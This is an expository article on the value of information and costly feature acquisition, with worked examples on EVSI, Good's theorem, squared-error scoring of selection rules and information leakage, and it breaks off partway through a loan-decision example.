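# Value of information and costly feature acquisition: choosing which signals to pay for under a fixed budget

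## What a signal is worth before it is bought

In decision theory, the value of information is how much seeing a signal before acting raises the expected payoff. Costly feature acquisition is the form this idea takes in statistics and machine learning. Someone must predict an unknown quantity, sees some facts for free, and can buy others, but cannot afford them all. The difficulty is that the buyer must estimate what a test or measurement is worth before knowing its result.

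### A doctor with a budget

A doctor learns a patient's age and sex at intake and can then order a blood panel, a scan or a biopsy, each at its own price. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025) point out in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* that ordering every test for every patient is expensive, burdens the patients and may delay their treatment. In machine learning, choosing case by case which costly measurements to make before predicting is called active feature acquisition. They find the same problem in marketing, in troubleshooting, where each diagnostic question takes up the user's time, and in robotics, where a measurement uses power or requires the robot to move.

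The outcome, Y, is the unknown quantity the doctor cares about, such as whether the patient has a certain disease. The cheap signals, X, are those the doctor sees for free, here age and sex. The expensive signals, Z1 to ZK, are the K tests on offer, which are called costly features in machine learning. A selection rule specifies which tests to order, given what the doctor has seen so far. A prediction rule uses the cheap signals and the results of any tests ordered to forecast Y. It has to handle missing results, since two patients may have had different tests. The budget limits spending, either for each patient or on average over patients.

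A bad forecast can come from either the selection rule or the prediction rule, so the two are easy to confuse. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) studies a medical cohort with free demographics and separately priced clinical, gene-activity and tissue panels. It trains one predictor on records with random parts masked, then uses it unchanged with every selection rule in the comparison, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of tests.

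### Acting now against acting later

Write u(a, Y) for the payoff from action a when the outcome is Y, and E for an expectation: the average over everything that might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability. A decision-maker who acts now picks the action with the highest expected payoff and can expect

V(now) = max_a E( u(a, Y) )

where max_a means the largest value over the available actions. A decision-maker who waits for a signal Z can pick a different action for each reading of Z. Nobody knows the reading beforehand, so the value of waiting is an average over readings:

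V(Z) = E( max_a E( u(a, Y) | Z ) )

The bar means "given". The value of information is V(Z) − V(now), before subtracting the price of the signal. If the decision-maker has already seen some cheap signals, every expectation above is also conditional on them, so the same test can be worth a lot for one patient and nothing for another.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines a signal's value as the expected performance of an ideal Bayesian agent with the signal minus the same agent's performance without it. Because the agent is ideal, this value is an upper bound on what the signal can add. A doctor who misreads lab reports will gain less from them.

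If the signal reveals the outcome itself, the difference is called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If the signal leaves some doubt, as a sample or test does, it is called the expected value of sample information (EVSI). No signal about Y can be worth more than learning Y itself, so a buyer can reject any offer priced above the EVPI without knowing how accurate the signal is. To judge a lower-priced offer, the buyer needs the EVSI. Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, state the usual rule that a source is worth obtaining only if its EVSI exceeds its cost.

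A manager can launch or drop a project. Launching gains 100 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, while dropping it yields 0. Launching has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so without further information she launches. With perfect information, she would launch only when the project will succeed, which raises the expected value to 0.4 × 100 = 40. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 40 − 10 = 30.

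Now suppose she can buy a test that is right 80% of the time, whether the project is a winner or a loser. Bayes' rule gives the chance of success after each result.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Chance of success given the result | Expected payoff from launching | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.44 | 0.73 | 59.1 | Launch |
| Unfavourable | 0.56 | 0.14 | −28.6 | Drop |

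With the test, the manager can expect 0.44 × 59.1 + 0.56 × 0 = 26. The EVSI is 26 − 10 = 16, so the test is worth buying at any price below 16. The EVSI also equals the losses the test avoids minus the profits it gives up. The test identifies 80% of the losers, which saves 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 24, but it also leads her to abandon 20% of the winners, which costs 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8.

Comparing 16 with a price in money assumes that the manager is risk-neutral over sums of this size. A risk-averse manager would have to find the price at which she is as well off buying as not buying, which may not be 16.

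For a test that is right with probability q, at least one half, the EVSI in this example is 70q − 40, or zero if that is negative. The test is therefore worth 23 at 90% accuracy and nothing below about 57%. A signal that cannot change the action has no value for that decision, even if it carries information. At 55% accuracy, for example, an unfavourable result lowers the chance of success from 0.40 to about 0.35. The manager breaks even at one in three, so she would launch after either result.

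### Conditional expectation and conditional variance

The fourth column of the table lists conditional expectations. Let Y now stand for the project's return, 100 or −50. The conditional expectation E(Y | Z) is the average return among projects with the same test result, which is 59.1 after a favourable result and −28.6 after an unfavourable one. When someone is trying to predict Y, the conditional expectation is also called the posterior mean.

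Before the test comes back, E(Y | Z) is uncertain. It will be 59.1 with probability 0.44 and −28.6 with probability 0.56, which average to 10, the manager's original expectation. The law of total expectation guarantees this for every signal, so if she expects the test to raise her estimate on average, her current estimate is too low.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the project it is 0.4 × 90² + 0.6 × 60² = 5,400. The conditional variance is the same calculation within a group of projects with the same test result, using that group's own mean. It is about 4,463 after a favourable result and 2,755 after an unfavourable one, for a probability-weighted average of 3,506. The remaining 1,894 is the variance of the two conditional means. In general, total variance equals the average conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional means. The first part is the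 uncertainty the buyer expects to be left with, and the second is the uncertainty the signal resolves. Parsons and Bao show that when the loss is squared error, the signal's expected value equals the second part.

A signal cannot raise the variance on average, though a particular reading can. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred and a positive test raises the chance to one in two, the doctor has more information but is far less sure whether the patient has the disease.

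### Why free information cannot hurt in expectation

I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, in a note of three pages. Let a0 be the action the decision-maker would take without the signal. Whatever reading z comes up, the best action given z does at least as well as a0, judged by the probabilities given z:

max_a E( u(a, Y) | Z = z ) ≥ E( u(a0, Y) | Z = z )

When we average both sides over the possible readings, the left side becomes V(Z). By the law of total expectation, the right side becomes E( u(a0, Y) ), which is V(now). Hence V(Z) ≥ V(now). The inequality is strict if some reading with positive probability would make a0 no longer the best action.

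Good's own version compares two orders of the same operations, adding and picking the best. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through it line by line. It can be shown in a grid with a row for each action and a column for each test result, where each entry is what that pair contributes to the expected payoff. For the project, launching contributes 26 under a favourable result and −16 under an unfavourable one, and dropping contributes 0 under both. An informed manager picks the best entry in each column and adds them, which gives 26. An uninformed manager must add up each row and pick the row with the higher total, which gives 10. The informed manager's figure can never be the lower one, because a sum of maxima is never less than the maximum of the sums.

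The best attainable expected payoff, plotted against the probability p that the project succeeds, is flat at zero up to p = 1/3 and then rises along the line 150p − 50. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line, and the curve is the upper edge of these lines. It is therefore convex, meaning that a chord between two points on it never passes below it. The 80% test moves the manager's belief from 0.4 to either 0.73 or 0.14. At p = 0.4, the chord joining the curve at these two beliefs has height 26 and the curve has height 10, so the EVSI is the difference, 16. The 55% test leaves both possible beliefs on the rising stretch, where the chord and curve coincide, so its EVSI is zero. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the general statement, in which a signal is a spread of possible later beliefs whose average is the present belief.

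True information can leave someone worse off. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 for certain; going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. The theorem guarantees only that information does not lower the average taken before it arrives. Here, finding out whether it is raining raises that average from 8 to 9⅓, since they can expect 10 two times in three and 8 the third time.

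*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a version of the guarantee for any signal and any set of choices, and applies it to markets where buyers may inspect information before deciding whether to pay for it. If inspection is free and the buyer can still decline to buy, inspecting cannot lower the buyer's expected payoff.

### Who thought of it

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, then a probability based on little evidence is as correct as one based on more, and it is hard to see why anyone should prefer to bet on the second. John Maynard Keynes had called much the same question "highly perplexing" in 1921. Good replied that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected payoff as acting on less, provided the cost of the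 extra evidence is negligible.

Others reached this result before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s on two manuscript pages, which Brian Skyrms found in 1986. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* reproduces Ramsey's diagram, the convex curve and chord described above. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a version in *Mind* in 1931 for a person who makes a long series of bets, with or without a closer description of each event. Torsell judges her argument substantially similar to Good's, though less general. Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

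Statisticians and engineers wanted a practical tool more than an answer to Ayer. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell studied when one experiment is more informative than another regardless of the decision being made. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), used the value of sample information to decide whether an experiment is worth running and how large the sample should be. Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of removing an uncertainty depends on the economic stakes as well as the probabilities, as the 55% test shows. Parsons and Bao complain that statisticians then largely neglected these methods, while medicine and other applied fields adopted them.

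### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms spells out several assumptions that are easy to miss, including that getting the signal doesn't change the outcome. His example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. A biopsy that spreads an infection violates the same assumption. The price of the test can include pain and inconvenience, but if the test changes Y, then the beliefs before and after are about different things and the averaging step in the proof fails.

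The possible lessons must also be true and must not overlap. Pettigrew describes a case with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4 around a circle. The learner finds out only that the true state is in a group of three, made up of that state and its two neighbours. The learner can bet on odd or on even, winning 4 if right and losing 6 if wrong, and rejects both bets without the evidence. In state 1, the evidence leaves states 4, 1 and 2. Two of these are even, so a learner who simply conditions on the evidence bets on even and loses 6. The same happens in every other state, so the learner is certain to lose even though the evidence is always true.

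The proof also assumes Savage's theory, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on the action. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by its expected payoff given that it is taken. In his variant of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the player to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand behind. An evidential reasoner would refuse a free look inside because they foresee that they would then take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the million is not there. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem also fails in games where one player's action changes the probabilities of the states.

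When buying signals, the assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the buyer updates correctly. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives a driving example. A truck in the next lane brakes 10% of the time. A car hidden behind it cuts in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck is braking. Changing lanes gains 1 if the truck is braking and the hidden car stays put, and loses 1 in every other case. A driver who cannot see the truck stays in the lane and gets 0. A driver who sees it braking but still puts the risk from the hidden car at 15% expects to gain 0.7 and changes lanes, but the true expectation is a loss of 0.2. Since the truck brakes 10% of the time, seeing it lowers this driver's average payoff by 0.02. A driver who updates to 60% stays in the lane and gets 0.

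Good's theorem uses the buyer's own probabilities to judge both the signal and the action that follows, so its guarantee holds only under those probabilities. A doctor who relies on a learned model does not have the true probability of disease given an arbitrary set of test results. As Aronsson and colleagues acknowledge, in practice one has only an approximation to it. If the approximation is poor for some combination of tests, buying one more test can lower the real average payoff even though its calculated value was positive.

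## Scoring a selection rule by conditional squared error

Good's guarantee holds for a buyer who updates correctly, which a learned model may not do. A buyer can avoid relying on the guarantee by measuring the error that the actual selection and prediction rules produce together. If the payoff is forecast accuracy, measured by squared error, then the expected reward is the negative of that error. This equality depends on several conditions, some of which are easy to break without noticing.

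### The expected reward of a purchase

A case arrives with cheap signals X = x. The selection rule picks a set S of expensive signals, which may be empty, and the buyer observes their values, Z_S. The prediction rule m turns everything seen so far into a number, m(x, Z_S), and the reward is

reward = −( Y − m(x, Z_S) )²

A perfect forecast earns 0 and any other forecast earns less. Each set has a score at each x, its conditional mean-squared error:

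Q(S, x) = E( (Y − m(x, Z_S))² | X = x )

The expected reward from buying S when X = x is −Q(S, x).

The two sides average over different cases, so their equality does not follow from the definitions alone. The buyer earns rewards only on cases where the rule bought S, while Q averages over every case with X = x, including any where the rule bought something else. The averages agree if the first group is no different from the second. A rule that computes S from x alone meets this condition, because it treats all cases with the same x alike. So does a rule that uses x to assign a probability to each possible set and then draws one at random. Its expected reward is minus the average of Q over the possible sets, weighted by those probabilities.

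Averaging over x gives the score of the whole rule. If the budget is a fixed limit on each case, the best rule picks the affordable set with the lowest Q at each x. Choosing a set at random cannot do better, because an average of Q values is never below the smallest of them. If the budget is instead an average across cases, spending more on one case leaves less for the others. A buyer who chooses signals one at a time must also consider how each purchase affects later ones. In both situations, the values of Q alone are not enough to find the best rule.

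### What the error consists of

Write M_S for the posterior mean, E(Y | x, Z_S). The forecast error splits into two pieces:

Y − m = (Y − M_S) + (M_S − m)

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term. Once the buyer knows Z_S, the second piece is a fixed number and the first averages zero, so the cross term vanishes:

Q(S, x) = E( Var(Y | x, Z_S) | x ) + E( (M_S − m)² | x )

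The first term is the variance left after buying signals, which no prediction rule can remove. The second is the penalty for forecasting something other than the posterior mean, which a better prediction rule could remove without buying another signal. *Economic variable selection* (Miyawaki and MacEachern, 2019) uses the same split to show that the conditional mean is the best forecast under squared error. The leftover variance doesn't affect which forecast is best, but it depends on which signals the forecaster has, so it matters when choosing which signals to buy.

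Suppose the prediction rule gives the posterior mean for every set, including the empty one. The penalty is then zero throughout, and the gain from buying S is the one Parsons and Bao give for squared error, now conditional on x:

Q(∅, x) − Q(S, x) = Var(Y | x) − E( Var(Y | x, Z_S) | x ) = Var( M_S | x )

So a set of signals is worth the variance of the forecast it will produce.

Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, use this equality to plan research on HIV prevalence in London by finding which uncertain parameter of their model would be most worth learning. They simulate many joint values of prevalence and the parameter, then regress prevalence on the parameter. The average squared residual estimates the variance in prevalence that would remain after learning the parameter, and the variance of the fitted values estimates the expected reduction.

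If the prediction rule is not the posterior mean, Q(∅, x) − Q(S, x) depends on both the information in the signals and the predictor's flaws, and it can be negative. It is still exactly the change in expected reward. The posterior mean is needed only to interpret the difference as the value of information to an ideal agent. A hospital that cannot replace an old risk calculator should compute Q with that calculator's predictions, because it wants to know how a test will affect the accuracy of the forecasts it will actually make.

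### Two groups and money for one signal

Half of all cases belong to group A and half to group B, and the buyer sees the group for free. Two expensive signals, Z1 and Z2, are independent with mean zero and variance one. In group A the outcome is Y = 3Z1 + Z2, and in group B it is Y = Z1 + 3Z2. The budget covers one signal per case.

Without a purchase, the best forecast is 0 and the error is 3² + 1² = 10 in either group. With Z1 bought in group A, the best forecast is 3Z1 and only Z2 remains unknown, so the error falls to 1. The gain of 9 equals the variance of the forecast 3Z1. In group B, the same purchase leaves 3Z2 unknown, so the error falls only to 9.

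| Purchase | Error in group A | Error in group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Z1 in every case | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z2 in every case | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Z1 in group A, Z2 in group B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last three rules spend the same amount on every case, so the drop from 5 to 1 comes entirely from matching the purchase to the group. An analyst who looked only at averages over the whole population would find Z1 and Z2 equally useful.

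These figures assume that the forecaster uses the group as well as the signal. Suppose one formula has to serve both groups. Among multiples of Z1, the best for the whole population is 2Z1. Its error in group A is 1 + (3 − 2)² = 2. Its error in group B is 9 + (1 − 2)² = 10, the same as buying nothing, even though Z1 carries information about group B. If the forecaster applies group A's formula, 3Z1, to group B, the error is 9 + (1 − 3)² = 13, so the buyer pays for a signal and forecasts less accurately than without it. In each case, Q equals the error the buyer will have.

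Xu, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Prediction with Foundation Models under Deployment Budgets*, ran a simulation with much the same structure. The paid signals are predictions from pretrained AI models that charge per query. One free feature determines which of two components dominates the outcome. Three inexpensive models track the first component well and three others track the second, and the budget covers either trio but not both. With 300 cases for training and 300 for validation, their method for choosing a fixed set had a mean-squared error of 0.524. Their method for varying the choice by input had an error of 0.327 and spent less on average. Noise that no purchase could remove accounts for 0.25 of each figure, so the avoidable error fell by about 70%. In a second simulation, one trio suited every input, so varying the choice could not help. The varying rule did slightly worse than the fixed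 set, 0.281 against 0.275, because it had more to learn from the same data.

### Rewards that weight some errors more than others

Adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the ranking of rules. If the reward is a − b(Y − m)² with b > 0, its expected value is a − bQ. The term a can vary from case to case, as long as the purchase doesn't affect it.

If the scale b varies only with x, Q still ranks the sets correctly at each x, but the plain average of Q over x no longer ranks the rules correctly. For example, buying Z1 for everyone and buying Z2 for everyone tie at 5 in the table above. If errors in group A count ten times as much as errors in group B, their weighted losses are (10 × 1 + 9) / 2 = 9.5 and (10 × 9 + 1) / 2 = 45.5, so a buyer restricted to one fixed signal should buy Z1.

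If the weight depends on the outcome, the posterior mean may not be the best forecast. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) compares plain and weighted squared error in a related problem, buying labels to train a model. In its one-dimensional regression tests, choosing labels by the ordinary variance-reduction score gave the lowest plain squared error, while a weighted version of that score gave the lowest weighted squared error. Payoffs that do not resemble squared error, such as those from the manager's choice between launching and dropping a project, are a separate question.

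### Choices that carry hidden information

Designers usually develop selection rules on old records in which every signal is already filled in, so they can easily let the choice of signals depend on a value that a real buyer would not have yet.

Let Y = Z1 + Z2, where Z1 and Z2 are independent signals, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Knowing either signal alone leaves a conditional squared error of 1. Suppose a rule buys Z1 when Z2 is +1 and buys Z2 otherwise, and the analyst refits the predictor on the resulting purchases.

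| Z1 | Z2 | Signal bought | Outcome | Refitted forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Z1 = +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | Z1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | Z2 = −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Z2 = −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The average error is 0.5, half of what remains after observing either signal alone. The refitted predictor uses the fact that Z2 is always +1 when the rule buys Z1, so buying Z1 reveals both signals for the price of one. Nobody could follow this rule in practice, because it requires knowing Z2 before deciding whether to pay for it.

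Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the same thing in methods for explaining image classifiers. These methods jointly train a selector, which has access to the whole image, to pick out the few pixels that matter, and a predictor to classify the image from those pixels alone. With a limit of one pixel per image, one such pair identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy, even though a single pixel gives very little information about the digit. The selector was in effect classifying the image itself and encoding the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the features determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, then a pair trained with a penalty for each selected feature reaches its optimum by selecting at most one.

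A common check is to train a fresh predictor on the selected inputs, but that predictor can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead propose training the predictor on random subsets that include each feature with probability one half, whatever its value, so the subsets contain no code to learn. In the example above, such a predictor forecasts the value of whichever signal it receives, and the average error returns to 1.

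This fixes the refitting problem, but some peeking rules can still do harm. Suppose each signal is 0 half of the time and otherwise +√2 or −√2 with equal chance, so that its variance is still 1. A rule that looks at both signals and buys a nonzero one if there is one leaves something unknown only when both are nonzero. That happens in a quarter of cases, each with an error of 2, so the average error is 0.5. Yet the predictor only forecasts the value of the signal bought, and the conditional error of either signal is still 1. The designer therefore has to keep unbought values away from the selection rule as well as from the predictor. Xu and colleagues replay each candidate rule on complete training records but reveal only the outputs it has bought. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) calls using the true missing values "cheating" and replaces them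 with likely ones, given the values already acquired.

The choice to buy a feature can reveal information without any cheating. In the two-group example, buying Z1 shows that the case is in group A, but the group is free information. If the rule buys Z1 only in group A, the best multiple of Z1 on the cases where the rule bought it is 3Z1, so refitting a formula that ignores the group even reduces its error from 2 to 1. The same pattern would be a leak if the group had a price. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level suggests that cardiac imaging will be informative, while a normal level suggests that a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that uses the troponin level to pick the right scan, but doesn't list troponin as a purchase, has used a blood test without paying for it.

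Doctors' choices can leak information into the records in a similar way. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, point out that a physician may order a test because of something that never reaches the database. Patients who had the test then differ from other patients with the same recorded signals, so the average error among them is not Q. Their "no unobserved confounding" condition rules this out by requiring that past choices depended only on recorded information.

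### Purchases and policies that change the outcome

Like Good's proof, Q depends on the assumption that buying a signal does not change the outcome. Q also requires that buying a signal does not change the other signals, and von Kleist and colleagues call these two requirements the assumption of no direct effect. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) also assumes that the rule alone determines which tests take place, and that one patient's tests do not affect another patient. These last two assumptions can fail in a hospital, because patients refuse tests or miss appointments, and too many orders at once can overwhelm the laboratory. If half the patients in group A refused Z1 for reasons unrelated to their health, the error in that group would be 5.5 instead of 1.

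Economic forecasters face a different problem because policymakers try to change the outcome being forecast. In Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, a forecaster chooses how precise a signal about the state of the economy to pay for. A policymaker has her own signal of the same state and acts on it before the outcome occurs. In the paper's worked example, the state and the noise in the policymaker's signal both have variance 1. She therefore estimates the state at half the value of her signal and offsets that estimate, so on average half of the state remains in the outcome. Uncertainty about the state then contributes only a quarter as much to the forecaster's squared error as it would without intervention.

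A signal of precision k costs the forecaster k/2. Without the policymaker, the best choice is k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.29 and costs 0.21. With the policymaker, the same purchase lowers the error by only 0.07, and the forecaster should buy nothing. An analyst who estimated Q from years without intervention would still recommend the purchase. A policymaker who reinforces the state instead of offsetting it makes the signal more valuable.

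Nieto-Barthaburu notes that professional forecasters' predictions of inflation and growth differ little at short horizons. This fits a model in which private information about a managed economy is hardly worth buying, but good public statistics could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for the effect of policy.

This policymaker ignores the forecast, so the outcome doesn't depend on what the forecaster bought, and Q is exact once the analyst computes it for the outcome as policy leaves it. This correction doesn't work if she reads the forecast and responds to it. Suppose the outcome is Z, with mean zero and variance 1, unless the policymaker subtracts the published forecast from it. If the forecaster buys nothing and publishes 0, the outcome is Z and the average squared error is 1. If he buys Z and publishes it, he expects an error of 0, but the policymaker's response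 brings the outcome to 0 and the average squared error is again 1. Publishing Z/2 would have been exactly right, because the response would have brought the outcome down to Z/2. A score computed from outcomes recorded when nobody was responding to the forecast would not show that publishing Z gains nothing or that publishing Z/2 is exact.

### Prices and stand-ins for the outcome

Q does not include prices. A buyer can account for them by considering only affordable sets, or by maximising −Q(S, x) − c(S), where c(S) is the price of the set in the same units as the error. Otherwise, a buyer who forecasts with the posterior mean would never have a reason to leave a signal unbought, because one more signal cannot raise Q. In group A, for example, buying Z2 alone lowers the error from 10 to 9, but at a price of 2 it also lowers the net reward from −10 to −11.

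Miyawaki and MacEachern let the price depend on which signals the set contains but not on the signals' values. A scan that leads to a paid follow-up whenever it shows a shadow breaks this assumption, though the buyer can fix the formula by using the expected price given x. Subtracting the price also assumes that a unit of money matters equally whether the forecast turns out well or badly.

Often the true outcome is unavailable, and the analyst scores forecasts against a stand-in W = Y + e. If the error e averages zero given the outcome and all the signals, then

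E( (W − m)² | x ) = Q(S, x) + Var( e | x )

The extra term is the same for every set, so it doesn't affect comparisons between sets. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, study this with US economic growth, which statisticians can estimate from spending or from incomes but never observe exactly. They show that comparisons need only a weaker condition, that the stand-in and the outcome have the same mean given the forecasters' information (here, X and every signal on offer). They also show that this condition is enough only for losses for which the mean is the best forecast, such as squared error. Under absolute error, a noisy stand-in can change which forecast appears better. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) likewise finds that a suitable stand-in preserves the ranking when one forecast of a mean dominates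 another. A noisier stand-in still makes it harder to tell two forecasts apart with a limited number of cases.

A stand-in whose errors are correlated with one of the signals is much more harmful. Suppose Y is the severity of an illness in group A, 3Z1 + Z2, and the analyst has only a severity grade, W = 3Z1 + 4Z2, from staff who saw the second test and gave it too much weight. Measured against W, the error is 16 after buying Z1 and 9 after buying Z2, so the analyst buys Z2 and forecasts 4Z2. The true error of that forecast is 3² + 3² = 18, compared with 1 if the analyst had bought Z1 and 10 if the analyst had bought nothing.

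### A predictor that no longer fits the purchases

The score is exact for the prediction rule used to compute it. Retraining that rule or changing its inputs invalidates the old scores.

*Resource-Efficient Feature Gathering at Test Time* (Gray and Storkey, 2016) considers a buyer who divides a budget among inputs, where spending more on an input makes it less noisy. The best predictor depends on how the budget is divided, because a noisier input should get less weight. For example, if Y has mean zero and variance 1, and the buyer has a single reading of Y with noise variance 1, the best forecast is half the reading, with an error of 0.5. If the buyer pays to reduce the noise variance to 0.25, the best forecast becomes 0.8 times the reading, and the error falls to 0.2. If the predictor still halves the reading, the error falls only to 0.31, so the buyer gets less than two thirds of the possible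 improvement.

Gray and Storkey therefore train the predictor and the division of the budget together. On a synthetic task of judging how far images of digits had been rotated, an equal division needed a budget 173% larger on average to match the learned division. On measurements from ocean buoys, it needed 13% more. The buoy dataset was small, which left less room to improve on an equal division.

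When purchases vary between cases, a designer can fit the predictor to all cases or only to those the rule sends to it. Xu and colleagues fit one prediction rule per set of models, using all the training inputs. This avoids the hidden code, since the predictor learns nothing from the rule's choice of that set, but it can increase the error. With a linear formula that gives Z1 the same effect in both groups, the two-group example would have an average error of 2, because 2Z1 is the best fit over both groups even though the rule buys Z1 only in group A. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, describes some that first train a predictor on random subsets and others that keep updating it with the cases their selection rule produces. After each update of the second kind, the designer has to recompute Q before comparing purchases.

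### Published versions with a price attached

Miyawaki and MacEachern take the idea of adding a price to squared predictive loss from a 1968 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Much of the machine-learning literature uses a classification loss instead of squared error. Janasek's *Acquisition of Costly Information in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2022) starts from a general payoff minus fixed prices, works it out for classification, and mentions regression only as a possible extension.

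| Work | What the money buys | Loss from the forecast | How the price enters | Can purchases differ between cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyawaki and MacEachern | Predictors in a regression | Squared error | Added to the loss | No |
| Jackson and colleagues | New data for a statistical model | Squared error, among others | Subtracted from the gain | No, the purchase is a single study |
| Nieto-Barthaburu | Precision of one signal | Squared error | Added to the loss | No |
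| Gray and Storkey | Less noise in each input | General | Fixed total budget | No |
| Janasek | Variables for classification | Payoff for each predicted and true class | Subtracted from the payoff | Yes |
| von Kleist and colleagues | Medical tests | Cost of a wrong diagnosis | Added to the loss | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Predictions from AI models | General, with squared error in the simulations | Limit on average spending | Yes |

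Adding a price to squared error requires a common unit. If the outcome is a temperature, the error is in squared degrees, and someone has to decide how large a reduction in that error would justify a test costing 50 euros. Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of a study only if the buyer can express it on the same scale as the loss. With a spending limit, nobody has to set a conversion rate in advance, although the limit implies one.

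Miyawaki and MacEachern also consider how to handle the signals left unbought. A forecaster can drop them from the model, or keep them and average over their likely values given the signals bought. If the beliefs about the missing signals are right, the second approach is preferable under Bayesian theory. Miyawaki and MacEachern nevertheless recommend dropping the unbought signals for routine use, because future records will never contain them and so new data could never correct a mistaken belief about them.

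The formulation of Xu and colleagues is the closest to the one above. It pairs a selection rule with a prediction rule, lets free features guide the purchase, and does not require the prediction rule to be the posterior mean. Under squared error, their expected loss from stopping with a set S, among inputs with the same free features, is Q(S, x) plus a multiple of the set's price. They prove, under some regularity conditions, that varying the purchase with the input is strictly better than any affordable fixed set whenever two kinds of input have different unique minimisers of that sum. Groups A and B are such a pair at any price per signal between 1 and 9 in units of squared error, because each group's best purchase there is its own strong signal alone.

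## When squared error measures what a decision gains

Most buyers want a forecast to help them make a decision, such as how much a factory should produce or whether a bank should approve a loan, and they earn nothing from accuracy itself. Whether a signal that lowers Q also raises the payoff depends on how the payoff varies with the action. For some payoffs, the reduction in squared error equals the gain in payoff up to a constant, but for others a signal can remove a lot of squared error without raising the payoff at all.

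### Payoffs that are quadratic in the action

A producer chooses a quantity a before knowing the price Y, and making that quantity costs a²/2. The profit is aY − a²/2. If the producer's posterior mean for the price is M, the expected profit is aM − a²/2, which is highest at a = M. The best action is therefore the posterior mean itself, and it earns M²/2 on average. The producer can expect E(M²)/2 with the signal and E(M)²/2 without it, so the signal is worth

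( E(M²) − E(M)² ) / 2 = Var(M) / 2

which is half the expected fall in variance. If the price is equally likely to be 8 or 12, learning it raises the expected profit from 50 to 52, and half the variance of the price is indeed 2.

This also holds for imperfect forecasts. A producer who acts on some other forecast m earns E(Y²)/2 − E((Y − m)²)/2 on average, so the rule with the lowest mean squared error earns the most. More generally, if the payoff is

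g(Y) + (b + cY)a − ka²/2

with k > 0, a signal is worth c²/(2k) times the variance of M. The factor c²/(2k) is the conversion rate between squared error and money that a buyer otherwise has to supply by judgement.

Squared error measures the gain only if the action can change freely with the forecast and the coefficient k is the same for every outcome. If the producer's capacity is 8, for example, the best quantity is 8 at either price, so learning the price is worth nothing. Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012) point out in *Information Choice Technologies* that economists still often assume a quadratic payoff because it is easy to work with and approximates many other objectives.

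When several quantities are unknown, the buyer must also decide how their errors combine. Jackson and colleagues show that if the loss is the square of a weighted sum of the errors, the relevant variance is that of the weighted sum. For example, a planner who already knows the total number of patients in two regions gains nothing from learning how they divide between the regions if only the total matters, but may gain a lot if each region must be staffed separately.

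### A loan decision that reverses the ranking

A bank gains 0.2 if a borrower repays and loses 0.8 otherwise. If p is the probability of repayment, lending has an expected payoff of 0.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = p − 0.8. Refusing pays 0, so the bank lends only when p is above 0.8.

Suppose an applicant's probability of repaying, p, is 0.5, and the bank can buy one of two signals. The first is a credit report that is right 70% of the time, so it moves p to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. The second is a check for a guarantor. Among applicants who would repay, 17% have a guarantor, compared with 3% of those who would not. The check finds a guarantor 10% of the time, and p then rises to 0.85. Otherwise, p falls to about 0.461.

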